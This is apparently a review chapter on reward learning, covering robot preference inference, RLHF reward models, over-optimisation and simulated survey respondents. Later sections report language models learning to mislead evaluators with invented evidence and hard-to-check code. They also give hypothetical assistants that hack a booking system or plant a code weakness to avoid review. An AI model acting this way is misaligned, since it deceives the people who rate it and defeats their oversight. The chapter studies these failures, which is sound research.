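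Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give the example of someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The usual methods infer from this variation that the person doesn't care about the laptop, although they do.

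Suppose these demonstrations leave the robot 95 percent sure that the person is indifferent to the laptop. Asked about the laptop, an indifferent person would choose either answer with equal probability, while one who cares would choose the wider gap 90 percent of the time. The robot therefore expects the question to yield only 0.025 bits of information. It expects 0.12 bits from a question about the cup's tilt, where two equally likely candidate preferences predict opposite answers, each with 70 percent probability, so it asks about tilt. If it had started with even odds on whether the person cares about the laptop, it would have expected 0.15 bits from the laptop question and asked that instead.

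A wrong starting belief also makes the robot slow to learn from the answers. If it did ask about the laptop and the person chose the wider gap five times, the probability that they care would rise from 5 percent to only 50. If the robot had started at 50 percent, the same five answers would raise it to 95 percent.

To describe such neglect, Merker and colleagues modify noisy rationality so that each feature has its own β, a measure of how carefully the person attended to it. A demonstration's probability then depends on the product of each feature's β and its weight. When the product is close to zero, the person may have been indifferent to the feature or may not have attended to it, and the demonstrations are consistent with either. The cake record posed a similar problem because it determined only the sum of a preference and a temptation.

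The robot can tell which features to ask about from the person's demonstrations. A feature that the person noticed and cared about should vary little from one demonstration to the next. How little depends on the feature, so the researchers simulate demonstrators who optimise it and others who ignore it, and compare the person's variation with both groups. They also use a language model to identify which features are likely to matter for the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. If the person now keeps well away from a laptop, for example, the robot can infer that they cared about that distance but had overlooked it before.

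### Correcting the belief before asking

Giving new demonstrations is more work for someone who has already struggled to attend to everything at once. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead correct the robot's starting belief and then have it ask for comparisons. The robot keeps what the demonstrations taught it about the features they covered well. For neglected features, it discards the estimates and treats a wide range of weights as equally plausible. For features the language model labels irrelevant, it sets the weights close to zero, and it holds them there more firmly the more often the model gives that label in ten runs. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so when the robot chooses questions by information gain, it asks about those features without needing a special rule.

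The researchers tested the corrected belief with a simulated seven-joint arm in two scenes. In one, the arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove, a person and an overhead rack. In the other, it carried a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't, such as the distance to a banana. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the features that mattered. The researchers tested every choice of one or two neglected features in both scenes, for a total of 20 configurations. They scored each robot by the true reward of the 20 new movements it ranked highest.

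The corrected belief outperformed the standard method by an average of 13.0 percent after 5 questions and 11.3 percent after 10 across the 20 configurations. The largest gap was 30.8 percent, after 4 questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations did not account for either the distance to the person or whether the utensil pointed at them. An early advantage is useful because people may not want to answer many questions.

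Setting only the irrelevant weights close to zero helped less, which suggests that much of the gain came from discarding misleading estimates. Correcting the belief also worked better than asking specifically about the neglected features while keeping the wrong belief about them. But if the robot wrongly classes a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it throws away a good estimate and has to learn it again from the answers.

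Merker and colleagues also ran the learned movements on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. When the original demonstrations had been given without regard to the distance from a cat, the standard method, after ten questions, still carried the knife much closer to the cat than the corrected method did. When they had been given without regard to the direction of the blade, all the methods behaved similarly. The available movements varied widely in blade direction, so comparing even randomly chosen pairs often revealed what the person wanted.

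### Telling people what to look at

The robot can also tell the person what it is trying to learn. In Merker and colleagues' method, the robot says before each comparison what it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and asks the person to focus on that. It then interprets the answer as if the person had ignored everything else.

Twelve people each used the robot with the corrected belief, with the explanations, with both and with neither. With each version, they answered ten questions about a task where the demonstrations had neglected the laptop and ten about a task where the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a person. Each change improved the learned reward, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. People also found the questions easier when the robot explained them, and their average workload fell from about 25 to 17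 on a 100-point scale. But they didn't feel that the questions covered the important parts of the task any better, and the study found no significant preference for the versions with explanations.

This test was easier than ordinary use. The researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, and the demonstrations came from a simulated person. They also told participants what the robot should aim for and showed them three good movements, so the study measured how well people could convey an assigned reward rather than their own wishes. The results show that explanations and a corrected belief can help when the robot has correctly identified the neglected features, but they don't show how often it would do so from a real person's demonstrations.

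Comparisons demanded less physical effort than demonstrations. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people from the earlier demonstration study, and physical demand averaged 3.8 out of 100 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations. The difference in overall workload was small enough to be due to chance.

In the simulations, directing attention to one feature helped early on but later reduced performance. Answers about the laptop alone don't show how much it matters compared with keeping the cup upright. The method also requires the squares of the weights to add up to at most 1. Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for keeping the cup upright and 0.6 for the laptop. If a run of consistent answers pushes the laptop's estimated weight up to 0.9, the other weight can be at most 0.44, and the robot will accept a tilted cup to stay further from the laptop. The later decline in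 performance appeared when the demonstrations had neglected one feature but not when they had neglected two. One participant in the study also wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention again as the robot learns, but they haven't tested when to do it.

### When none of the candidates fits

The corrected belief can restore a neglected feature only if the feature is on the robot's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot whose list is incomplete. Its owner keeps pushing its arm down because they want it to carry cups close to the table, but height above the table isn't on the list. An ordinary learner would favour whichever candidate reward best explains the pushes, even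 if none explains them well.

Bobu and colleagues make the robot estimate β, the person's apparent reliability, along with the reward, instead of fixing β in advance. If one of the candidate rewards is right, the person's behaviour should look fairly sensible under it, and the estimate of β will be high. If β is low under every candidate, either the person is acting almost at random or the robot's model lacks something they care about. Bobu and colleagues first presented the method for physical corrections in 2018 and later extended it to demonstrations.

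Suppose the two options in each choice differ in value by 1. If 90 percent of a person's choices match the best candidate, the estimated β is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If even the best candidate matches only 55 percent, β is 0.2. When two candidates predict opposite choices, observing one more choice multiplies the odds between them by 9 in the first case but by only 1.2 in the second. The robot with the incomplete list therefore updates very little after each choice, which is sensible when none of its candidates explains the person's behaviour well.

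The robot can't tell from a low β which feature is missing, or whether the person was just careless. A high β doesn't prove that the model is right either, since a model without temptation would get one by reproducing the record of evening cake exactly. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if it has many candidates to choose from. It may need a lot of varied input before no single candidate can explain all of it. They tested the method only on movement tasks with few features.

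Better questions can't make up for a model that is too simple, but there is a strong case for choosing them carefully when each one takes a lot of a person's time. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies assistive robots whose settings a person has to try before comparing them, which takes about two minutes per question. The robot learns how its settings affect the person and how much the person values those effects. It picks each trial based on how much it expects the result to reduce its uncertainty about close comparisons. In simulation, it needed 413 questions to predict preferences with 10 percent error, compared with 958 when the questions were random. Asking 545 fewer questions would save a person about 18 hours.

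But the simulated users' rewards were curved, as when someone wants more support up to a point and less beyond it. When Park and Collins gave the robot a linear reward model, in which more of something is always better or always worse, its error levelled off above 10 percent. With a flexible model, the robot chose its questions in the same way but kept improving. Leaving out an effect that the users cared about also raised the error sharply, while adding irrelevant ones did only modest harm. Milli and colleagues found much the same with their obedient robots. All the users were simulated, so it isn't clear how curved real people's preferences are.

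### When random questions are safer

If the robot's model is right, choosing its own questions doesn't bias what it learns, because it accounts for which question produced each answer. If the model is wrong, the choice of question can change what the robot concludes. Suppose the laptop's owner values each centimetre of clearance at 0.3 for the first 10 centimetres and at nothing after that. The robot assumes that every centimetre is worth the same, either 0.05 or 0.15 with equal probability. The extra time needed for each centimetre lowers the detour's value by 0.1. The robot can ask whether the owner would accept a detour that adds 10 centimetres of clearance or one that adds 40.

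| | Adds 10 cm | Adds 40 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Net value if each centimetre is worth 0.05 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Net value if each centimetre is worth 0.15 | +0.5 | +2 |
| Information the robot expects | 0.04 bits | 0.47 bits |
| True net value to the owner | +2 | −1 |
| Share of the time the owner accepts | 88% | 27% |

The robot always asks about the longer detour, because it expects ten times as much information from the answer. After ten questions, the owner will typically have refused seven times, and the robot will put the odds at about 3,000 to 1 that a centimetre is worth only 0.05. If most of its ordinary trips involve the shorter detour, it will then refuse a detour that the owner wants. Ten questions about ordinary trips would typically have produced nine acceptances and odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of the higher value, which would have led the robot to the right decision.

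This happens because a learner with a wrong model settles on the candidate that best fits the person's answers on average, across only the questions it asked. A question that is highly informative under the model may involve an extreme case where the model is badly wrong. If the designer doubts the model, it is safer to ask random questions drawn from the situations in which the robot will act. Drawing them from every movement the arm could make would not give the same protection, because most of those movements might be just as unusual.

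Varied questions also make the error easier to detect. If the robot asks only about the longer detour, it can attribute the three acceptances in ten to carelessness. If it asks about both detours, it finds that the owner usually accepts 10 centimetres and usually refuses 40. No fixed value per centimetre fits that pattern, because any such value would make both detours worthwhile or neither. The estimated β then falls, as in the method of Bobu and colleagues, and the robot has a reason to distrust its model.

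Chosen questions can also do worse than random ones even when the reward model matches the users. Park and Collins found this with simulated users for a simpler version of information gain, both on the easiest comparisons and in the task with the most outcomes to learn about. They suggest that the rule favoured questions in regions where the robot had little data, where its candidates disagreed mainly because they extrapolated differently.

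A robot could correct for its own choice of questions by giving more weight to answers about common situations and less to answers about rare ones. That works only if it has asked about the common situations, which the robot in the detour example never did. It might do better to choose most of its questions for the information they would provide and draw a few at random from its ordinary trips. It could then check its predictions against the random answers before learning from them. If one question in five were random, ten of every fifty questions would be about the shorter detour. After settling on 0.05, the robot would predict that the owner would accept about four of those ten, but the owner would accept about nine.

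## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The robots in the last section each learned a few weights from ten or fifteen answers. Nobody can list the features that make a good reply to anything a person might type, so the developers of language models replace the weighted sum with a large neural network and train it on thousands of comparisons. The network is less likely to leave out a feature altogether, as one robot did with height above the table. But it also scores texts unlike any that people have compared, and the developers then train the language model to produce whatever scores highest.

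### From comparisons to a trained model

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) describes the three stages of the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a language model to imitate replies written by people. They then show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to the answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its replies score higher with the reward model.

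Fitting the reward model is a form of reward inference. It assumes the Bradley–Terry form of noisy rationality and uses the network's scores for the two replies as their values. The training loss for a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the network scored the chosen reply 1 point higher than the other, and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if it scored the chosen reply 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network in many small steps to reduce the average loss, until its scores rank replies roughly as people do.

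Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, made this work with large networks, though on simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. With 700 such comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. With 900, which took less than an hour, a hopping robot learned to do backflips. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, and a person could hardly have demonstrated a backflip with the robot's body.

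### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. For these tests, the labels came from each task's true reward, so they contained no human error. In the normal version, the reward model kept learning from new comparisons while the player trained. In one altered version, all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.

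That version did badly. In the tennis-like game Pong, it sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the same rally went on forever. The early clips showed a beginner's play, and a reward model trained on them captured only part of the true reward. As the player changed, it reached situations that the clips hadn't covered. The robot that asked only about long detours made a similar mistake.

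Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with their method for choosing which pairs of clips people should compare. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and asked people to compare the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They call the method a crude approximation and would have preferred to choose pairs by value of information, but they left that to future work.

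### Why optimisation finds the errors

Suppose a reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 correctly but gives the highest score to the remaining one, which is bad. It would look almost perfect in a test on random replies. If the language model writes one reply, the chance of getting the bad one is 0.1 percent. If it writes 10 and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance is about 1 percent. With 1,000 replies it is 63 percent, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. The language model needs no information about the mistake, because keeping the highest-scoring reply favours replies that the reward model overrates.

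Researchers call this method best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, but it works by making high-scoring replies more likely in the first place.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several ways in which a score can come apart from quality. The mildest is random noise. If a reply's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve, then the expected quality of a reply that scores s above average is

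s · Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)]

If quality and noise have equal variances, a reply that scores 3 above average has an expected quality 1.5 above average. A higher score still predicts a better reply, so this kind of noise can't explain why quality eventually falls.

Training against a reward model lowers the true quality of replies only if the model's errors grow as replies move away from the ones people compared. Suppose people compared replies of 100 to 300 words, and each extra 100 words made a reply better by 1 point, so that a 300-word reply is worth 3 points. Beyond 300 words, each extra 100 makes it worse by 1 point, but nobody compared replies that long. A reward model that continues the upward line gives an 800-word reply 8 points, when its true value is 3 − 5 = −2. Gao and colleagues also use length as their example, and they had seen trained models write very long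 answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### A curve for over-optimisation

Measuring this effect with people would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and trained smaller reward models, of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They then optimised against each smaller model and checked how the resulting replies scored with the large one.

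They measured how far optimisation had moved the language model by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n selection the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 replies gives d = 2.4 and choosing the best of 60,000 gives d = 3.2. The true reward, measured from the starting model's average, followed the curve

true reward = d(a − b·d)

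The constant a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 the true reward is back where it started, and beyond that the optimised model is worse than the one the developers started with. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline.

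These values make the curve easy to follow but are unrealistic for best-of-n selection, where reaching d = 5 would mean choosing among about 200 billion replies. If b is 0.2 instead, the peak is half as high and comes at d = 2.5, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 replies.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000, and the prediction held. For reinforcement learning, d(a − b·ln d) fitted better. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, so the two curves are not on the same scale.

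Larger reward models had a smaller b, so developers could safely optimise against them for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In these experiments, the penalty did no more than stopping early would have done, although this result may depend on the training settings.

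### What later work confirmed and revised

Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods well, but a curve with a d² term, like the one for best-of-n, fits about as well, so the evidence for the rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for either formula. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

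Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of K from the starting model, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{ln M, K})

The derivation treats the quality of each possible reply as an independent draw from a bell curve. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies and give no information about any others. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of 2M draws, and the expected maximum grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. The divergence sets the other limit, because a model that stays close to its starting point can't concentrate its probability on the best replies, even if those replies have been identified.

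Developers should therefore let K grow in step with ln M. Optimising less than this wastes some of the information in the comparisons, while optimising more means relying on scores that the comparisons don't support.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest trained reward model, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak reward. But ln M without the root accounted for 99.0 percent, and it fit slightly better than the square root when the labels were noisy, so the test is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. If the rule held exactly, doubling the gain from 600 comparisons would require 600⁴, or about 130 billion. The researchers haven't yet tested the rule with human labels, with comparisons chosen along the way or with reinforcement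 learning.

Their proof also helps to explain the fall in Gao and colleagues' curve. The ideal reward model in the proof scores each reply by its expected quality given the comparisons, so a reply the comparisons give no information about gets an average score. Selecting harder by such scores can't lower the expected quality, so the gain flattens out but doesn't fall. A fall means that the reward model is giving scores that its data don't support, like the 8 points for an 800-word reply. However, the ideal model's expectations are correct only if the behavioural model behind them is correct.

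### Fresh labels

Developers can reduce over-optimisation by pausing from time to time to collect comparisons of the language model's current replies and train the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that each round has the same a and b and that the distances add up. Splitting a distance d into k rounds then adds b·d·ln k to the final reward. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, one long round to d = 4 gains 1.8, while four rounds of 1 each gain 4 in total, because each round uses only the steep early part of the curve. They warn that the gain can't keep growing as rounds get ever shorter. Retraining the reward model also doesn't reduce the losses from random noise.

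*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much fresh labels help a 9-billion-parameter language model. A fixed version used only comparisons between replies from the starting model. A periodic version collected new comparisons and retrained everything after every 25,600. An online version adjusted both the reward model and the language model after every 64. The last version was also online but chose which replies to compare. For each prompt, it generated sixteen replies and used 100 small networks attached to the reward model to predict the outcome of each possible pairing. It then selected the pair on which the predictions varied most for comparison.

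All three alternatives did much better than the fixed version. The one that chose its pairs needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match what the fixed version achieved with 200,000. The researchers project that a million comparisons would achieve as much as a billion, but they extrapolated this from curves fitted to far smaller numbers.

Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. The usual training signal for a reply is the predicted probability that it beats the reply it is compared with, minus a half, so training discourages likely losers as strongly as it encourages likely winners. Asghari and colleagues avoided the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every signal.

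The tenfold saving depends on a simulated rater. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback answered every question using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the same model judged the results. The experiment shows that a system can quickly learn what this rater prefers from fresh, well-chosen questions. If the final language model had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes, its measured performance would have gone up.

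### Choosing which replies to compare

Asking about current replies and choosing the most informative pairs are separate improvements, and the evidence for choosing pairs is weaker. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared chosen pairs with random ones in online DPO, so both versions had fresh labels. They used language models of up to 7 billion parameters, with other AI systems as judges. Choosing pairs did little or nothing to consistently increase how often the judges preferred the trained model, and each round of questions and training took about twenty times as long as with random pairs. The researchers suggest that a capable model's own replies are already varied enough for random pairs to be informative.

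The rule they tested may partly explain this result. It picked the prompts for which the language model's output was most uncertain, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in implied reward. If that difference is 3, the model already gives one reply a 95 percent chance of winning, so the answer can provide at most 0.28 bits of information. The disagreement rule used by Asghari and colleagues instead selects pairs whose outcome is uncertain. In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Their system asks people to compare "positive" with "Neutral" rather than "Positive" with "Positive sentiment", which would reveal almost nothing about what people want.

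Choosing pairs rather than drawing them at random did help Oh and colleagues limit the loss of accuracy on standard tests. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90 percent of comparisons against their starting versions while their average accuracy on these tests fell by more than 10 points. Very small changes in a run could determine whether this happened. When the researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, its accuracy fell by an average of 12 points with random pairs, with great variation between runs, and by 0.4 points with chosen pairs. Choosing pairs helped the stronger models much less.

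Other studies report that choosing which replies to compare makes better use of labels. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) matches or beats earlier methods with a sixth of the data. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) pair replies the way a Swiss-system chess tournament pairs players, while also estimating how informative each pairing would be. Their method does significantly better than random pairing when labels are few. But *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that selection methods tend to perform similarly when labels are very noisy, and that they differ less with larger models than with smaller ones.

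The price of a label also matters. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. Halving the number of comparisons would have saved about $18, which wouldn't pay for much extra computing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) addresses more expensive labels, such as those for medical assistance, where each may need an expert's careful judgement.

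*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) suggests caution about experiments with simulated raters. When its labels came from the true reward, its method for choosing questions did as well as or better than the alternatives on most tasks. When the labels came from a crowd of real people, none of the methods tested did better by choosing questions than by asking random ones. The paper suggests that people in the crowd may have wanted different things.

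### Raters who disagree

The usual reward model gives each reply one score, so it cannot represent two groups with different tastes. Suppose six raters in ten prefer a brief reply to a thorough one by 3 points, and the other four prefer the thorough one by 6. Under noisy rationality, the first group chooses the brief reply 95 percent of the time and the second almost never does. Together they choose it 57 percent of the time, so the reward model scores the brief reply higher by ln(0.57/0.43) = 0.3, even though the raters on average prefer the thorough reply by 0.6.

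The pooled model implicitly compares the strength of different people's preferences, so it doesn't avoid the problem that a point of preference may not mean the same thing for everyone. It counts a strong preference for little more than a moderate one, and treats disagreement as noise around a shared preference. A language model trained on it will give everyone the brief reply, even though it could have given each group the reply that group wanted.

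Pooled answers may not fit any set of scores. Suppose one rater ranks three replies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model can't score A above B, B above C and C above A, so the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for each pair. More comparisons would confirm the 67 percent majorities but leave the model's predictions at 50 percent.

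Even a single rater can depart from the Bradley–Terry formula, which implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference between two options grows. People sometimes press the wrong button however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which makes at least 5 percent of answers wrong. Without this allowance, a reward model fitted to answers split 95 to 5 would estimate the difference as 2.9, even if it were really 10.

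When raters disagree, a system that chooses its questions also has to choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review of the field, points out that how informative a comparison is can depend on who answers it. If raters split 57 to 43 because they belong to two groups with different preferences, asking more unidentified raters the same question only makes the estimate of that split more precise. The system can learn which group a rater belongs to by asking the same identified person several questions.

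### Raters who can't check the work

All the experiments on the over-optimisation curve used a model's judgement as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a second gap, between what raters choose and what they want. They cite a robotic hand, also trained on human comparisons, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this second gap with human evaluators, on tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. In one task, a language model answered questions about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to test each one. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly, and they didn't know whether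 a reply came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the question task, the researchers trained one reward model on judgements of similar answers and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For the programming task, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the checks their evaluators made.

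| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong replies accepted, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators were right less than half the time. Their error rate rose by more than their approval rate, so they must have been rejecting more correct answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

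The trained models learned to pick out or invent evidence for wrong answers, though nobody had rewarded deception on purpose. They also wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' tests but failed others. Wen and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter models and short time limits, and evaluators with an afternoon for each program would presumably have made fewer mistakes. But people also have limited time for each comparison in ordinary training, and more capable models will produce work that takes longer to check.

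New labels don't solve this problem if they come from the same people under the same conditions. Showing some of the raters more of what happened may not solve it either. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, imagines someone who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system and gives them another customer's table. The person sees a confirmed booking and approves.

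Suppose raters who see only the outcome prefer the stolen table to an honest "it's full" 90 percent of the time, and raters who see the assistant's actions always prefer honesty. If one rater in five sees the actions, the stolen table still wins 72 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model gives it the higher score. Honesty wins only if more than 44 percent of raters see the actions. It would be better to collect comparisons only from raters who can see what the assistant did, even if there were far fewer of them. The reward model would then need the actions as input too, or it couldn't distinguish a stolen table from an honest booking.

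### A model that knows better than its target

Dragan, a co-author of many of the papers on robots and inference discussed above, gave that talk after almost a year working on AI safety at Google DeepMind. A decade earlier, Dragan had worried that a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a house of cards because it lacked the information that people value such things. By 2024, a language model could predict that the owner would probably want to keep it. Dragan now worries that training doesn't use this knowledge. A language model may correctly predict that people would object to something even though the reward model used to train it gives that thing a high score.

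In Dragan's example, developers reward a coding assistant when its changes to a program are deployed. Reviewers miss subtle faults, so the reward model learns to score changes highly if they get deployed, whether or not they do what people want. An assistant capable enough to plan in new situations might then decide that its best option is to plant a weakness in the code that lets it deploy changes without review. Dragan accepts the usual objection that a system clever enough to think of this would also know that nobody wants it, but argues that this makes things worse. A system that wrongly believes people want its changes has no reason to hide them, so people get many chances to correct it, whereas one that knows they would object can better meet its own target by keeping them from finding out.

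*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) found that agents learned something about the preferences of people in their environment without being trained to serve them. Extracting what the agents had learned let a predictor of those preferences learn from less data. The paper left using such a predictor as the reward for future work.

Developers could ask the language model what people would want and train towards its answer. This would help in the restaurant case, where the rater sees only a confirmed booking, but an assistant that took someone else's table has a record of doing so and can predict that the user would disapprove. Dragan calls the idea promising but gives an example of why it wasn't ready in 2024. A model was asked whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It said no when it had to explain its answer, but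 yes when it was asked for only a yes or no.

If wording affects a model's answers at random, developers can ask the same question in several ways and take the majority answer. With five wordings, a model that is right 80 percent of the time would then be right 94 percent of the time. But asking again doesn't help if the model misunderstands the case, just as it doesn't help with people who always misreport what they want. Newer models may contradict themselves less, but they can still be consistently wrong.

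If the answers are used for training, a search through thousands of replies would tend to find the ones the model misjudges, even if it were right about 999 in 1,000. Any other reward model has the same problem. If the assistant that took the table also answers the question about it, admitting what it did lowers its reward, so training teaches it to say that the user wouldn't mind. A separate copy that gains nothing from either answer would be more reliable, but it would need access to the assistant's actions and might share the assistant's mistaken beliefs about people.

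Dragan also proposes that a reward model should remain uncertain about what the comparisons don't settle, instead of committing to one reward function. If its data only show a little persuasion doing good, it shouldn't predict that a lot would do more good. This would help with the 800-word reply but not, as Dragan says, with systematically biased feedback. If a thousand people approve of their stolen tables, the feedback gives the model no grounds for uncertainty.

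The model's answers could be more useful for checking the assistant than for training it. Suppose a separate copy reads the record of each booking and flags four out of five stolen tables, along with one honest booking in fifty. If one booking in a hundred is stolen, a person would have to review about 28 of every 1,000 bookings and would find 8 of the 10 stolen tables. These rates would hold only if nobody trained the assistant to avoid being flagged, because that training would favour thefts that the copy misses.

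## Simulated people in place of real respondents

Several of the experiments on reward models used an AI system in place of human raters because asking people is slow and expensive. Researchers now also have language models answer opinion surveys as if they were members of the public, play the customer in tests of AI agents, and choose the better of two replies for a training set.

Questioning a simulated person is a form of inference, even though it looks like asking. The answer comes from a behavioural model that the network formed from text, so it can't contain anything about a person that wasn't already in the network or the prompt. If the shopping machine asks a simulation of its owner whether they prefer cake or fruit, it gets the network's prediction, which will be wrong if the network is wrong about the owner.

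### Respondents built from a description

Argyle and colleagues proposed simulating survey respondents in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They wrote short first-person backstories from demographic details and had GPT-3 answer questions in each voice. They could correct for groups that appear too often in the training text by choosing backstories to match the make-up of a population. They called this silicon sampling, and used the term algorithmic fidelity for a model's ability to reproduce the attitudes of many groups. GPT-3 reproduced patterns from American surveys well enough for them to consider the method promising.

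The method assumes that the description contains most of what determines a person's answer, and that the model has learned how people who fit it respond. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) cites several studies, including Santurkar and colleagues (2023) and Bisbee and colleagues (2024), which found that simulated answers were distributed differently from real ones. Researchers usually attributed the difference to gaps in the training data or to the later training that makes models agreeable.

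Results since then depend heavily on the subject. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a success in 57 surveys about personal-care products, which had 9,300 human responses. The model wrote a free-text reaction to each product, and a program converted it to a rating by comparing it with reference statements. The simulated product rankings matched the human ones about 90 percent as well as people's own repeated answers did. The same paper cites a much weaker result from the European Social Survey. Naming the respondent's country in the prompt raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from about zero to 0.52, but the correlation varied widely between questions.

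Language models do more than match the wording of similar questions. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), three of them generally predicted answers better than two methods based only on text similarity. But when *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and some smaller models on household heating choices, most of the simulations were less accurate than a mixed logit model. Mixed logit is a conventional behavioural model that assumes noisy rationality, with preferences that vary from person to person.

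### What an interview adds

Simulations should be more accurate when the model has a richer description of each person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked to each of them for about two hours about their lives and views. They also took surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave a language model different parts of each person's record and had it predict answers withheld from it. The figures below come from a revised version of the study that uses Claude Opus 5.5, and cover 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey.

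| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

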